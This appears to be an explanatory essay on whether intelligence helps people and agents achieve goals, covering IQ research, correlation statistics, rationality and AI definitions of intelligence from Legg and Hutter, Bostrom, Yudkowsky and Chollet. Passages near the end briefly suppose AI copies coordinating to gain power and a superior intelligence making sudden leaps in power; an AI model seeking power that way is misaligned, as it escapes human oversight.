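# Does greater intelligence make people and other agents better at achieving their goals?

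## The question and the ideas it depends on

In everyday use, intelligence is the ability to understand, reason and learn, and most people expect it to help them get what they want from life. Veenhoven and Choi (2012), who compared IQ with happiness, say people commonly assume that smart people cope better with life and are happier as a result. Psychologists test that expectation by comparing people's scores on mental tests with how their work, health and happiness turn out. Philosophers ask what makes a choice rational or wise, and theorists of artificial agents ask whether more capable agents pursue their goals more consistently.

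Some very able people fail at their own aims, even in fields they know well. John Allen Paulos, a mathematics professor at Temple University, lost a large sum on shares in WorldCom, a telecommunications company. Holt (2003), in *He Figured the Odds, And They Still Beat Him*, retells the story from Paulos's own book. Paulos's policy had been to put his money in index funds, which spread it across a whole market, and he knew the theory that favoured doing so. But when some unexpected money arrived early in 2000, he bought WorldCom shares instead. When the price fell, he bought more to lower the average price he had paid. He filtered out bad news, then began buying on margin (with money borrowed against the shares) and carried on after the first demand for extra cash. According to Institutional Investor's *new math*, the price fell from $47 to $5 over the 18 months in which he was buying, and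 he finally sold. In the Mail & Guardian, Paulos recalled the episode as "frighteningly disjointed from my professional life".

The collapse of the investment fund Long-Term Capital Management is harder to interpret. John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1993 to trade on small gaps between the prices of related assets. Hoyt and Neale (2001), in *Long-Term Capital Management (A), Rise and Fall*, call its staff the smartest group of such traders ever assembled, and two of them went on to win the Nobel prize in economics. The fund did extremely well for several years, and the partners' own stake grew from $150 million in 1994 to $1.6 billion in 1998 (*A $4.5bn hole in the hedge*, Times Higher Education). That summer Russia defaulted on its debt. The fund had little money in Russia, but other investors sold what they held elsewhere to cover their Russian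 losses, and prices moved against the fund. It lost $550 million on August 21 alone. Within five weeks the partners had lost everything they had put in, and some were in debt.

Paulos had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it, whereas the partners at Long-Term Capital Management acted on theirs. In *Arbitrage*, MacKenzie describes the fund as highly skilled even though it failed. Its failure could have been due to poor judgement, bad luck, or both. Both stories became famous because they were surprising, so they are not evidence of how often clever people fail. They do show that ability and expertise don't guarantee success.

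### The argument

One can write out the ordinary expectation as an argument with three premises:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to solve problems of any kind.
2. Achieving a goal is a matter of solving problems.
3. People who have the capacity use it on their goals.

If all three hold, more intelligent people achieve their goals better. To conclude that they also live better, one needs another premise:

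4. The goals they choose are worth achieving.

The first premise has respectable support. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson 1994), a public statement on what intelligence researchers agree about, defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. This definition is common but not unanimous. Of the 100 experts who replied in time to the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's invitation to sign the statement, 52 signed and 48 declined, though only seven declined because they thought it misrepresented the mainstream. Four disputed the concept of general intelligence itself.

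Experimental History's *Why aren't smart people happier?* starts from the same definition, which implies that people with more of this capability should plan better, get more of what they want and repeat fewer mistakes. The essay then rejects that definition. It argues that intelligence tests contain only well-defined problems, which have stable rules, clear limits and an agreed way to tell whether someone has solved them. Choosing a career or finding a life partner has none of these features, so skill at well-defined problems need not carry over to such choices.

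The second premise is open to doubt because some goals can't be secured by any amount of problem-solving. Paulos wanted to beat the stock market. Under the efficient market hypothesis, which Holt explains in the same review, a share's price already reflects all the available information, so nobody can beat the market except by luck. Paulos thinks the hypothesis holds approximately and most of the time. To that extent, his mathematics could have helped him choose a sensible goal, such as matching the market, but could not have helped him achieve the one he chose. Competition can also limit what intelligence achieves. If two people want the same job, making both of them cleverer still leaves one without it.

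The third premise is about conduct. Someone may know exactly what to do and never start, or start and give up. The disposition to set goals, act on them and persist is usually called agency, and intelligence as defined doesn't guarantee it. Paulos had plenty of persistence, but he didn't apply his ordinary critical judgement to his investments.

The argument also has a gap, because the conclusion compares people by how well they achieve their goals, and none of the premises covers how much those goals differ in difficulty. A gifted physicist may spend forty years failing to overturn a theory while a less gifted neighbour achieves every modest goal they set. A fair comparison has to hold the goal fixed or measure something most people want, such as health or a decent income.

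### Three things "reliably" could mean

Someone who accepts the argument will probably say that intelligence reliably helps people reach their goals. That could be true by definition, because some theorists define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Paulos's losses would then be evidence that he was less intelligent than his career suggested. But no observation could refute the claim if it were true by definition, and we still wouldn't know whether an IQ test measures intelligence in this sense.

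Or the claim could be true on average, meaning that across a large group, those with more intelligence do better. This is a factual claim, and most of the human evidence bears on it. Gottfredson defends a version of it, writing that people with higher IQs have better odds of success, but that a high IQ does not guarantee it.

The most demanding reading is that a particular person facing a particular decision can depend on intelligence to help. Even an excellent average can be a poor guide to an individual case. *Crunching the Market's Numbers* (Chang, 2003) gives an example from Paulos. An investor starts with $10,000 and each week puts all of it into a newly listed company, selling at the end of the week. Half of such shares rise 80% and half fall 60%. After two weeks, the four equally likely results are $32,400, $7,200, $7,200 and $1,600. The average is $12,100, yet three investors in four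 have lost money. Over a year the average grows to $1.4 million, while the most likely result is $1.95, because a few investors' enormous gains raise the average. The link between intelligence and success is far less lopsided, but drawing conclusions about a person from a group requires the same care.

### IQ and the general factor

To test whether the claim is true on average, researchers need to measure intelligence, and they nearly always use an IQ score or something close to it. An American Psychological Association task force report, by Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, in *Intelligence* (1996), explains the scale. By convention, the average score is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15, so about 95% of people score between 70 and 130. IQ stands for "intelligence quotient" because testers once divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age.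 Today the score shows how a person compares with others of the same age. A child who scores 100 at six and again at eighteen has learned a great deal in between, but so have their peers.

A single number for intelligence makes sense only if people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and the evidence that they do is older than the IQ scale. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys' examination results at a preparatory school with their musical ability and with how fine a difference in pitch they could hear. Every measure correlated positively with every other. The correlation was highest between classics and French, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.70 between classics and mathematics, and even mathematics and pitch had a correlation of 0.45. The subjects also ranked in nearly the same order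 whichever measure they were compared with. Classics had the highest correlation with almost every other measure, and French usually came next.

A single shared factor would produce that pattern. If the factor alone links two subjects, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with the factor. A subject closely tied to the factor will therefore correlate strongly with all the rest. Spearman concluded that all the abilities he had measured shared one function, or group of functions, but he added that so large a claim needed far more evidence. Psychologists now call this shared factor the general factor, or *g*.

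Later research has repeatedly confirmed the positive correlations, but their cause is less certain. Neisser and colleagues list theorists who have interpreted *g* as a kind of mental energy, a general ability to reason abstractly, an index of how fast the nervous system works, or a mere statistical regularity. They point out that the correlations are consistent with a single underlying ability but do not prove that one exists, since schooling, for instance, could raise several abilities at once. This uncertainty matters less for the question of success, because a score can predict how people fare whether or not it reflects a single ability.

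### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. At 1 or −1, knowing one is enough to predict the other exactly, though at −1 one falls as the other rises. Researchers often square *r* to get the share of the variance, or spread, in one quantity that the other accounts for. When *r* is 0.5, that share is 25%.

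Percentages of variance are hard to picture. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, proposed a more natural translation. Pick two people at random. What is the chance that the one with the higher score also has the better outcome? If score and outcome together follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the chance is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

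with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.3 the arcsine is about 0.305; dividing by π gives 0.097, and adding a half gives 0.597, or 60%.

The formula comes from geometry. When the gap between the two people in score and the gap between them in outcome are scaled to the same typical size, the outcome gap equals *r* times the score gap plus √(1 − *r*²) times an independent random part. On a graph with the score gap on one axis and the random part on the other, the possible pairs scatter evenly in every direction from the centre. The pairs in which the first person is ahead on both score and outcome fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*), out of the full circle of 2π. The pairs in which the second person is ahead on both fill an identical wedge on the opposite side. The formula gives the share of the circle that the two wedges cover together.

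Wuensch (2015), in *CL*, tabulates the results, which are lower than many people would guess:

| Correlation (*r*) | Share of variance (*r*²) | Chance that the higher scorer has the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

For comparison, the heights of fathers and sons correlated at 0.40 in data from 1896, so if Joe is taller than Sam, the chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son is 63%. Height runs in families, but knowing which of two fathers is taller doesn't reliably predict which son is taller.

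If an outcome correlates with IQ at 0.5, the best guess for someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, is one standard deviation above average on that outcome, well ahead of most people. But outcomes among people with exactly that IQ still vary 87% as much as they do in the whole population, and about one in eight of these people will fall below the general average. Real figures can be similar. Neisser and colleagues cite a finding that occupational status among people with the same IQ can vary 88% as much as it does in the population at large. An employer who hires hundreds of people can profit steadily from a correlation of that size, but a single applicant can't rely on it in the same way. Spearman noted that a correlation measures a tendency and takes exceptions into account, such as the best musician in the school he studied, who was far from the top in other subjects.

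Two things can also be correlated without one causing the other. Children from richer homes tend to have higher intelligence test scores and better prospects, so home background could explain some of the correlation between scores and prospects.

### Rationality and practical wisdom

Much of the remaining variation comes from luck and circumstance. Some may come from differences in how people make choices, which philosophers and psychologists describe in their own terms.

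Instrumental rationality is choosing means that suit one's ends, given what one believes. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps to quit. The standard is whether a person's choices fit their aims and beliefs, so a person can meet it and still fail to achieve their aims. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol that she believes is gin. Her choice suits her end given what she believes, but it will not get her a gin and tonic.

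Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. The example doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the woman's belief met this standard. It was false but reasonable if the bottle had a gin label and an unbroken seal, and unreasonable if the room smelled of petrol. Paulos is a clearer case of failing to use evidence, because he filtered out the bad news about WorldCom.

Practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is good judgement about which ends are worth pursuing, how to weigh them against one another, and what to do in the particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing it would achieve his end. Philosophers who think that reasons for action depend only on what a person wants must accept that he ought to press it. Those who think only some ends are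 worth having can say that he would be making a mistake. The fourth premise of the argument needs a standard like theirs for judging ends.

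## Intelligence defined as the ability to achieve goals

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which makes its link with success true by definition. They want a measure that applies to more than people, and IQ scores can't be used to compare a person with a dog or a chess program. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed the definitions that psychologists and others had proposed into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition as a formula.

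### The formula

In each round of their model, the environment gives the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent then chooses an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

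The agent's aim is always to collect as much reward as it can. The rules of the environment fix what earns reward, so winning a chess game, finding food or solving a puzzle can each serve as the goal. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, described by a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
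- μ (mu) is one environment, described by a rule that gives the probability of each new observation and reward.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
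- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is the sum over all the environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The cap of 1 on rewards deals with a problem about timing. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 and the other has about 90. After 1,000 rounds the explorer has 936 and the other has about 900. To decide which has done better, we need to know how much early rewards are worth compared with late ones. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a discount rate for every agent, so they built the relative value of early and late rewards into each environment.

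The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights wouldn't add up to a finite total. Favouring simple environments also rewards agents for preferring simple explanations, as IQ tests do. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which a tester would mark wrong.

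To see how the sum works, suppose there are only two environments, a coin game with a complexity of one bit and a maze with a complexity of two, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. (Real programs are much longer.) A specialist scores 0.9 in the coin game and 0.1 in the maze, for a total of 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475. A generalist scores 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The generalist's total is slightly higher, even though it is much worse at the game with more weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, would have a very low score because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

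V is an expected reward, so an intelligent agent can still lose. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Players get the note only if they say yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. So even when intelligence is linked to success by definition, the link is to expected success across many situations. Paulos's losses on WorldCom came from one run in one environment, and would lower an estimate of his score only a little.

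The formula gives every agent the same goals, so none can score well by picking easy ones, as the physicist's contented neighbour did. An agent also gets no credit for working out the best action if it never takes it. The ordinary argument relied on the doubtful premise that people use their capacity to pursue their goals, but the formula makes doing so part of what intelligence means. Legg and Hutter accept this, writing that if an agent had no wish to use its intelligence, that intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence".

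### Which environments count most

The weights depend on the reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. The formula doesn't specify this machine, so Legg and Hutter have to pick one. If the maze's program took three bits on a different machine, the maze's weight would fall to 1/8 and the specialist would overtake the generalist, with a score of 0.4625 against 0.4. Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to be minor for highly capable agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

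Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any policy a computer could follow, however foolish, can score close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. They construct a machine that puts most of the weight on an environment in which any departure from that policy brings zero reward forever. A suitable machine can also push AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original measure, close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

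*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes another criticism, which applies even to sensible machines. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few at or below 100 bits. An agent could therefore perform very badly in nearly every possible environment and still score very well.

Some evidence points the other way. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the formula into a practical test by drawing random programs from a simple reference machine and using them as environments. The test behaved sensibly on the first machine tried and on several slight variants of it, though the paper calls this a single data point. Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived, so their theorem doesn't show that natural ones give silly rankings. It does show that the formula can't rank agents until someone has decided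 which environments matter most. For people, it would be reasonable to give the most weight to situations they actually meet, such as job interviews, illnesses and quarrels, but the theory of computation can't supply those weights.

### Rival definitions

Other writers define intelligence by how an agent reasons. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes it to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", which he also describes as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This is close to instrumental rationality, with skill at prediction added. Bostrom argues that almost any level of it could go with almost any final goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could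 still plan superbly and so be highly intelligent. (Some philosophers use a wider notion, on which an intelligent agent can also reconsider its goals.)

On Bostrom's definition, intelligence does not guarantee success. A prisoner in solitary confinement may reason perfectly and achieve very little. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to do better because they are more likely to recognise which actions would serve their goals, but this is a prediction, not part of his definition, and it could fail in a particular case.

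In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts instead from the results an agent gets. He proposes measuring the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got. A smaller fraction means more optimisation power. If only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the agent has exerted 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Each further bit halves the fraction. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means getting outcomes the agent ranks highly in many different fields without using too many resources.

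A task that seems easy can score more bits than one that seems much harder. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, imagined a program that has to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code will do it. Producing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song seems much harder, but it scores fewer bits because many more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the identical digits look easy only because people see the short solution at once. An agent trying strings at random would find them harder to produce than the song.

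The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people bring about unlikely outcomes. Yudkowsky proposed dividing the bits of optimisation by the resources used, but he soon admitted that this was naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind's target is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times smaller, so the second mind is probably much better designed. Yudkowsky fell back on a ranking, in which one agent counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

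François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, moved further away from defining intelligence as success. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had. Chollet chose this definition because developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying endless training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can infer that they have a general ability to learn. We can't infer this from a chess program's skill, which may reflect only the ability of its programmers.

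Chollet's definition and Legg and Hutter's can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose one player starts a biased coin game with the best answer built in, and another learns it in ten rounds. The first player collects more reward, but the second has shown more ability to acquire a skill. Legg and Hutter are willing to call a huge table of ready-made answers intelligent if it works across enough environments. On Chollet's definition, the table would show very little intelligence because it has learned nothing.

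*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the reasoning test that Chollet built around his definition, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. That comparison is based on the cost of running the systems, which is only a rough guide to how efficiently they learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions the definition itself, arguing that learning efficiently is clearly a sign of intelligence but that the everyday notion covers more. If Chollet is right, though, intelligence helps most with goals that call for new skills. It helps less when experience already supplies the skill, which is why an experienced plumber will fix a boiler sooner than a brilliant beginner.

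### Intelligence and power

Hanson's question returned in a sharper form in May 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). Patel had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. One can set out the objection in steps:

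1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains.
2. The most powerful rulers have more of this ability than anyone else.
3. So the most powerful rulers are the most intelligent people, and Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.
4. Almost nobody believes that, so the definition must be wrong.

Patel concludes that his definition of intelligence was in effect a definition of power. He grants that such rulers are very competent, but he thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Trump can do what he does because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, however well he reasons. Redefining intelligence as skill with abstract concepts doesn't help either, since physicists don't run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less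 with this skill than with height, though he offers no figures.

The claim about rulers is the weak step, because Legg and Hutter's formula compares agents in the same environments, with the same available actions. A president and a clerk who give the same order are in different environments, because people obey only the president. To compare their intelligence, one would have to know how each would do as president, as a clerk, and in many other positions. A ruler's record shows only how one person did once in one position, and part of it may be luck. The same point answers Hanson's argument and is consistent with Yudkowsky's idea of comparing agents that have the same resources. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Legg and Hutter quote, included a similar restriction when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

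The reply doesn't fully deal with the case of Stalin, because he was a shoemaker's son who had to acquire his authority before he could use it. Winning allies and outmanoeuvring rivals involve choosing actions, so skill at them is part of intelligence under Legg and Hutter's definition. Someone who finds it absurd to call Stalin a genius may be thinking of academic ability, which the definition doesn't single out.

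The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* distinguishes this kind of skill from what its author calls keyholder power. A billionaire moves money by logging in to an account, and a king rules because he is the heir. Both use access granted to them by systems that other people built. Intelligence lets someone gain access they were not given, as a hacker does. The author accepts that much charm is social intelligence, but thinks that power comes mostly from power already held. The author also expects that a vastly superior intelligence could make sudden leaps in power, but doubts that any individual has made such a drastic leap since human institutions began.

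Others have replied to Patel that intelligence can strongly influence power without being the only influence. Charisma, ambition and a taste for risk matter too, but someone with an IQ of 70 would be very unlikely to become president. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence and power correlate at 0.3 and both follow the normal distribution. If only one person in 3.5 million is as powerful as a ruler, that ruler is five standard deviations above average in power. The best guess for the ruler's intelligence is then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 122. About one person in 15 is at least that intelligent, or four million people in a country of 60 million. So rulers could easily be less intelligent than many physicists even if intelligence helped everyone who sought power.

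Whether extra intelligence helps is an empirical question. It might even hurt in some settings, for instance if a candidate looks weak for pausing to think on television. Anyone who defends intelligence in this way also accepts Patel's main point, that intelligence and power are different things and only evidence can show how closely they are related.

A reader who answered Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the human pattern might not carry over to machines. People need one another because abilities and authority are spread across many individuals, and those who can direct a group end up with power. An AI system could run as thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals. Such copies would not have to win one another's trust, and together they might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. That would remove one obstacle that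 Patel describes. The copies would still need computers, money and some way to act in the world, and the reader adds the condition that someone gives them the opportunity. Patel also expects AI to work in groups, but thinks that automated firms will win by outcompeting others in ordinary markets. (He believes that intelligence matters more to the success of whole societies than to that of individuals, which is a separate claim.)

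### When thinking is not the bottleneck

Some sceptics doubt that intelligence makes much difference even to people who already have power and resources. They argue that materials, money and equipment often limit a project more than thinking does. A physicist can have a perfect plan for an experiment and still have to wait for a shipment of niobium, and then for next month's funding to buy more. A particle collider can run only a limited number of experiments in a day, and building another takes metal, factories and years of work.

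A rule from computing makes the argument precise. If a share *s* of a project's time goes on things other than thinking, faster thinking can't speed the project up by more than a factor of 1/*s*. For example, a project that needs four months of thought and six months of waiting takes ten months. Doubling the speed of thought shortens it to eight months, and instantaneous thought would shorten it to six, so faster thinking can't speed this project up by more than a factor of about 1.7.

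The sceptics also argue from history that brainpower isn't what limits progress in physics. Far more people can become scientists today than in the early twentieth century, when physics drew on a small group of mostly well-off European and American men. If brainpower were the constraint, they say, physics should have sped up enormously, but they think it has slowed down since the 1950s. This is weak evidence, because adding people is different from adding ability, and the easier discoveries may have come first.

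Their critics mainly object that *s* isn't fixed. A better thinker can reduce the waiting by choosing a more informative experiment, learning more from existing data or finding a substitute for niobium. In the example, a researcher who found a way to skip half the experiments would save three months. The critics also say that the sceptics focus too narrowly on new science. Many people are poor even though the knowledge that could make them richer already exists, and many firms waste effort because their staff pursue their own interests. More intelligent planning might help with both.

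The size of *s* also varies by goal. It is close to zero for someone trying to prove a theorem and close to one for someone waiting for a bone to heal. Legg and Hutter's definition is compatible with all of this, because it ranks agents without implying that the gaps between them are large. One of their examples is a very complicated environment that gives every agent the maximum reward, whatever it does. The most intelligent agent possible would do no better there than one that did nothing.

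### Whether any measured trait fits the definition

Accepting this definition is not enough to tell whether a particular person or machine is intelligent. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would score. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

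Chollet warns that a machine's high score on one task may reflect knowledge that its developers built in, so it is a poor guide to how the machine would do on other tasks. For people, the obvious measure is IQ, but Yudkowsky doubts that a test built around human differences can reveal what intelligence is in general. He compares this approach to designing an aeroplane using a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. He adds that figures for the value of IQ in the job market cover only differences between humans, and asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. The gap between people and chimpanzees could therefore matter a great deal even if the gap between an IQ of 100 and one of 130 mattered little.

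Legg and Hutter raise a further reservation when discussing a test made up of letter sequences much like those in IQ tests. The person taking it studies a pattern and supplies the missing letter, and nothing they do affects the next question. In most of life, what people do changes the situation they face next. Legg and Hutter write that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". IQ could still be a good guide to how well people achieve their goals, but only if people who are good at fixed, well-defined questions also tend to be good at handling situations that change as they act.

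## What intelligence tests measure and what they leave out

Gottfredson and the other signers of the 1994 statement thought that tests with fixed answers show something about how people handle less orderly situations. They defined intelligence as a broad capability for making sense of one's surroundings and "figuring out" what to do, which goes beyond book learning and "test-taking smarts", and they held that tests measure it well. Some tests use words and numbers, while others use only shapes and simple ideas like up and down, but the signers thought they all measure the same intelligence. They accepted that the tests don't measure creativity, character or personality.

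The main evidence for this breadth is the positive correlations that Spearman found. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni accepts the correlations but thinks psychologists have misinterpreted them.

### An ability that may be general only among test questions

In Experimental History, Mastroianni makes an argument that one can set out in four steps:

1. A standardised test needs questions with indisputable answers.
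2. Only well-defined problems have indisputable answers.
3. So every test question is a well-defined problem, whatever its subject.
4. The correlations between tests therefore show an ability that is general among well-defined problems, and are no evidence of an ability to solve other kinds.

Matching synonyms and finding the area of a trapezoid look like very different tasks because one uses words and the other uses shapes. Mastroianni compares this apparent difference to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length appear unequal. Even if Spearman's statistics are sound, the general factor could have little to do with a question such as "Should I be a dentist or a dancer?"

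A matrix puzzle, a common kind of IQ question, has all four of Mastroianni's marks of a well-defined problem. Such a puzzle might show a grid of three rows and three columns. Each row has its own shape, and the number of copies rises from one to three across the row. The bottom row shows one square, then two squares, then a gap, and the test taker picks the missing picture from eight options.

| Mark of a well-defined problem | Matrix puzzle | Dentist or dancer |
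|---|---|---|
| Stable relationships between the variables | The same rule adds one shape at each step in every row | Pay, health and tastes change, and so does how much each of them matters |
| Agreement on whether there is a problem and whether someone has solved it | Three squares is the answer, and anyone can check it | Parents may see a problem where their child sees none, and nobody finds out how the other career would have gone |
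| Clear boundaries, with a finite amount of relevant information and possible actions | Eight pictures to study and eight options to choose from | Almost any fact could matter, and there are many other careers |
| A repeatable method | Looking for the rule along each row works on similar puzzles | What suited someone at 21 may not suit them at 31 |

The two cases differ greatly, but only in degree. Part of the career question is arithmetic, such as comparing the cost of dental training with a dentist's likely income. Someone who is good at well-defined problems should do that part better, but may be no better at deciding how much money they would give up to dance.

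If intelligence tests contain only well-defined problems, we can't use the correlations between the tests to learn whether the same ability also helps with problems that aren't well defined. Mastroianni claims that the two kinds of problem "require completely different problem-solving skills", but he needs evidence from outside the tests to support that.

### Looking for a second ability

A psychologist could test whether there is a separate ability to handle poorly defined problems by measuring how well people do at several of them, such as calming a child, settling a quarrel and hosting a party. The psychologist would have to show that people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, and that this skill is only loosely related to IQ.

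Mastroianni offers no such measurements. His main evidence is that people with higher IQs are hardly any happier, which he takes to mean that they are no better at living a life they like. He also describes very able people who made serious mistakes. Bobby Fischer, one of the greatest chess players, denied the Holocaust. John Sununu, who supposedly has an IQ of 176, had to resign as George H. W. Bush's chief of staff after flying to dentist appointments on military jets. Like Paulos's losses, these stories are memorable because people expected better, and Mastroianni doesn't compare how often more and less intelligent people make such mistakes.

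In the comments at Experimental History, one reader objected that skill at the two kinds of problem might be highly correlated. The reply was that the happiness data are evidence against this, because everyone has bills to pay and people to please, so a person who was better at solving every kind of problem should have a measurably better life.

Other readers doubted that happiness is a good test of problem-solving. Some people put status, money or their values ahead of it, and genes may account for much of how happy a person usually feels. If so, even an excellent problem-solver might be only slightly happier than average. Suppose IQ correlates at 0.6 with skill at running one's life, and that skill correlates at 0.2 with happiness. If IQ has no other connection with happiness, the two will correlate at 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A survey could easily find almost no link between IQ and happiness,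 even though IQ predicts the skill fairly well.

Mastroianni rejects the popular theory that people have about eight separate intelligences, partly because its supporters rarely look for evidence. He says that when they do, they find that people who score high on one tend to score high on the others. This is a fair test of whether abilities are separate, but the second ability that Mastroianni himself proposes hasn't passed it either.

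### Performance in messy jobs

Work provides better evidence than happiness, because supervisors can judge how well someone does a job and some jobs are much less well defined than others. Gottfredson and the other signers write that a high IQ is a greater practical advantage when situations are more novel, ambiguous, changing or unpredictable. They say people generally need a high IQ to perform well in management and the professions, and that it is a considerable advantage in crafts, clerical work and police work but less of one in unskilled jobs. If tests measured only skill at well-defined problems, one would instead expect scores to matter most in routine jobs, where the rules are stable.

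Mastroianni agrees that IQ predicts how well people do in school and what kind of job they get. But he could reply that a complex job isn't necessarily a poorly defined one. The signers list having many facets among the things that make a setting complex, and a well-defined problem can also have many facets. An engineer does harder calculations than a cleaner, and IQ might predict the quality of those calculations without predicting how well the engineer calms an angry client. A single rating of overall performance can't separate these parts of the job. Still, test scores correlate with performance in complex jobs, so the ability behind them is probably useful for more than questions like those on the test.

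### Novices and experts

The same problem can be well defined for an expert and poorly defined for a novice. To someone who knows nothing about cars, an engine that won't start could have any number of causes. A mechanic knows the likely ones and the order in which to check them. For the mechanic, the problem has clear boundaries and a repeatable method, which are two of Mastroianni's four marks of a well-defined problem.

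Mastroianni accepts that whole societies can go through this change. Landing on the moon was a hopelessly vague idea for most of history, because it makes sense only to people who know the moon is a rock rather than, say, a god. He adds that most well-defined problems were once poorly defined.

This weakens his case against IQ. Gottfredson's definition of intelligence includes learning quickly and learning from experience, so a more intelligent person might need less time to make an unfamiliar problem familiar. A higher IQ could then help people with poorly defined problems, even though no IQ test contains any.

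People seem to get better at defining problems with experience. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) describes an exercise in which people read one or two pages about a difficult situation, along with documents such as memos and emails. They then explain what they think the main problem is, which information they relied on and what they would do. In early results from the US Army, captains scored higher than lieutenants, who had less experience. But the researchers based the scoring on experts' answers, so some of the captains' advantage may have come from having learned to think like other officers.

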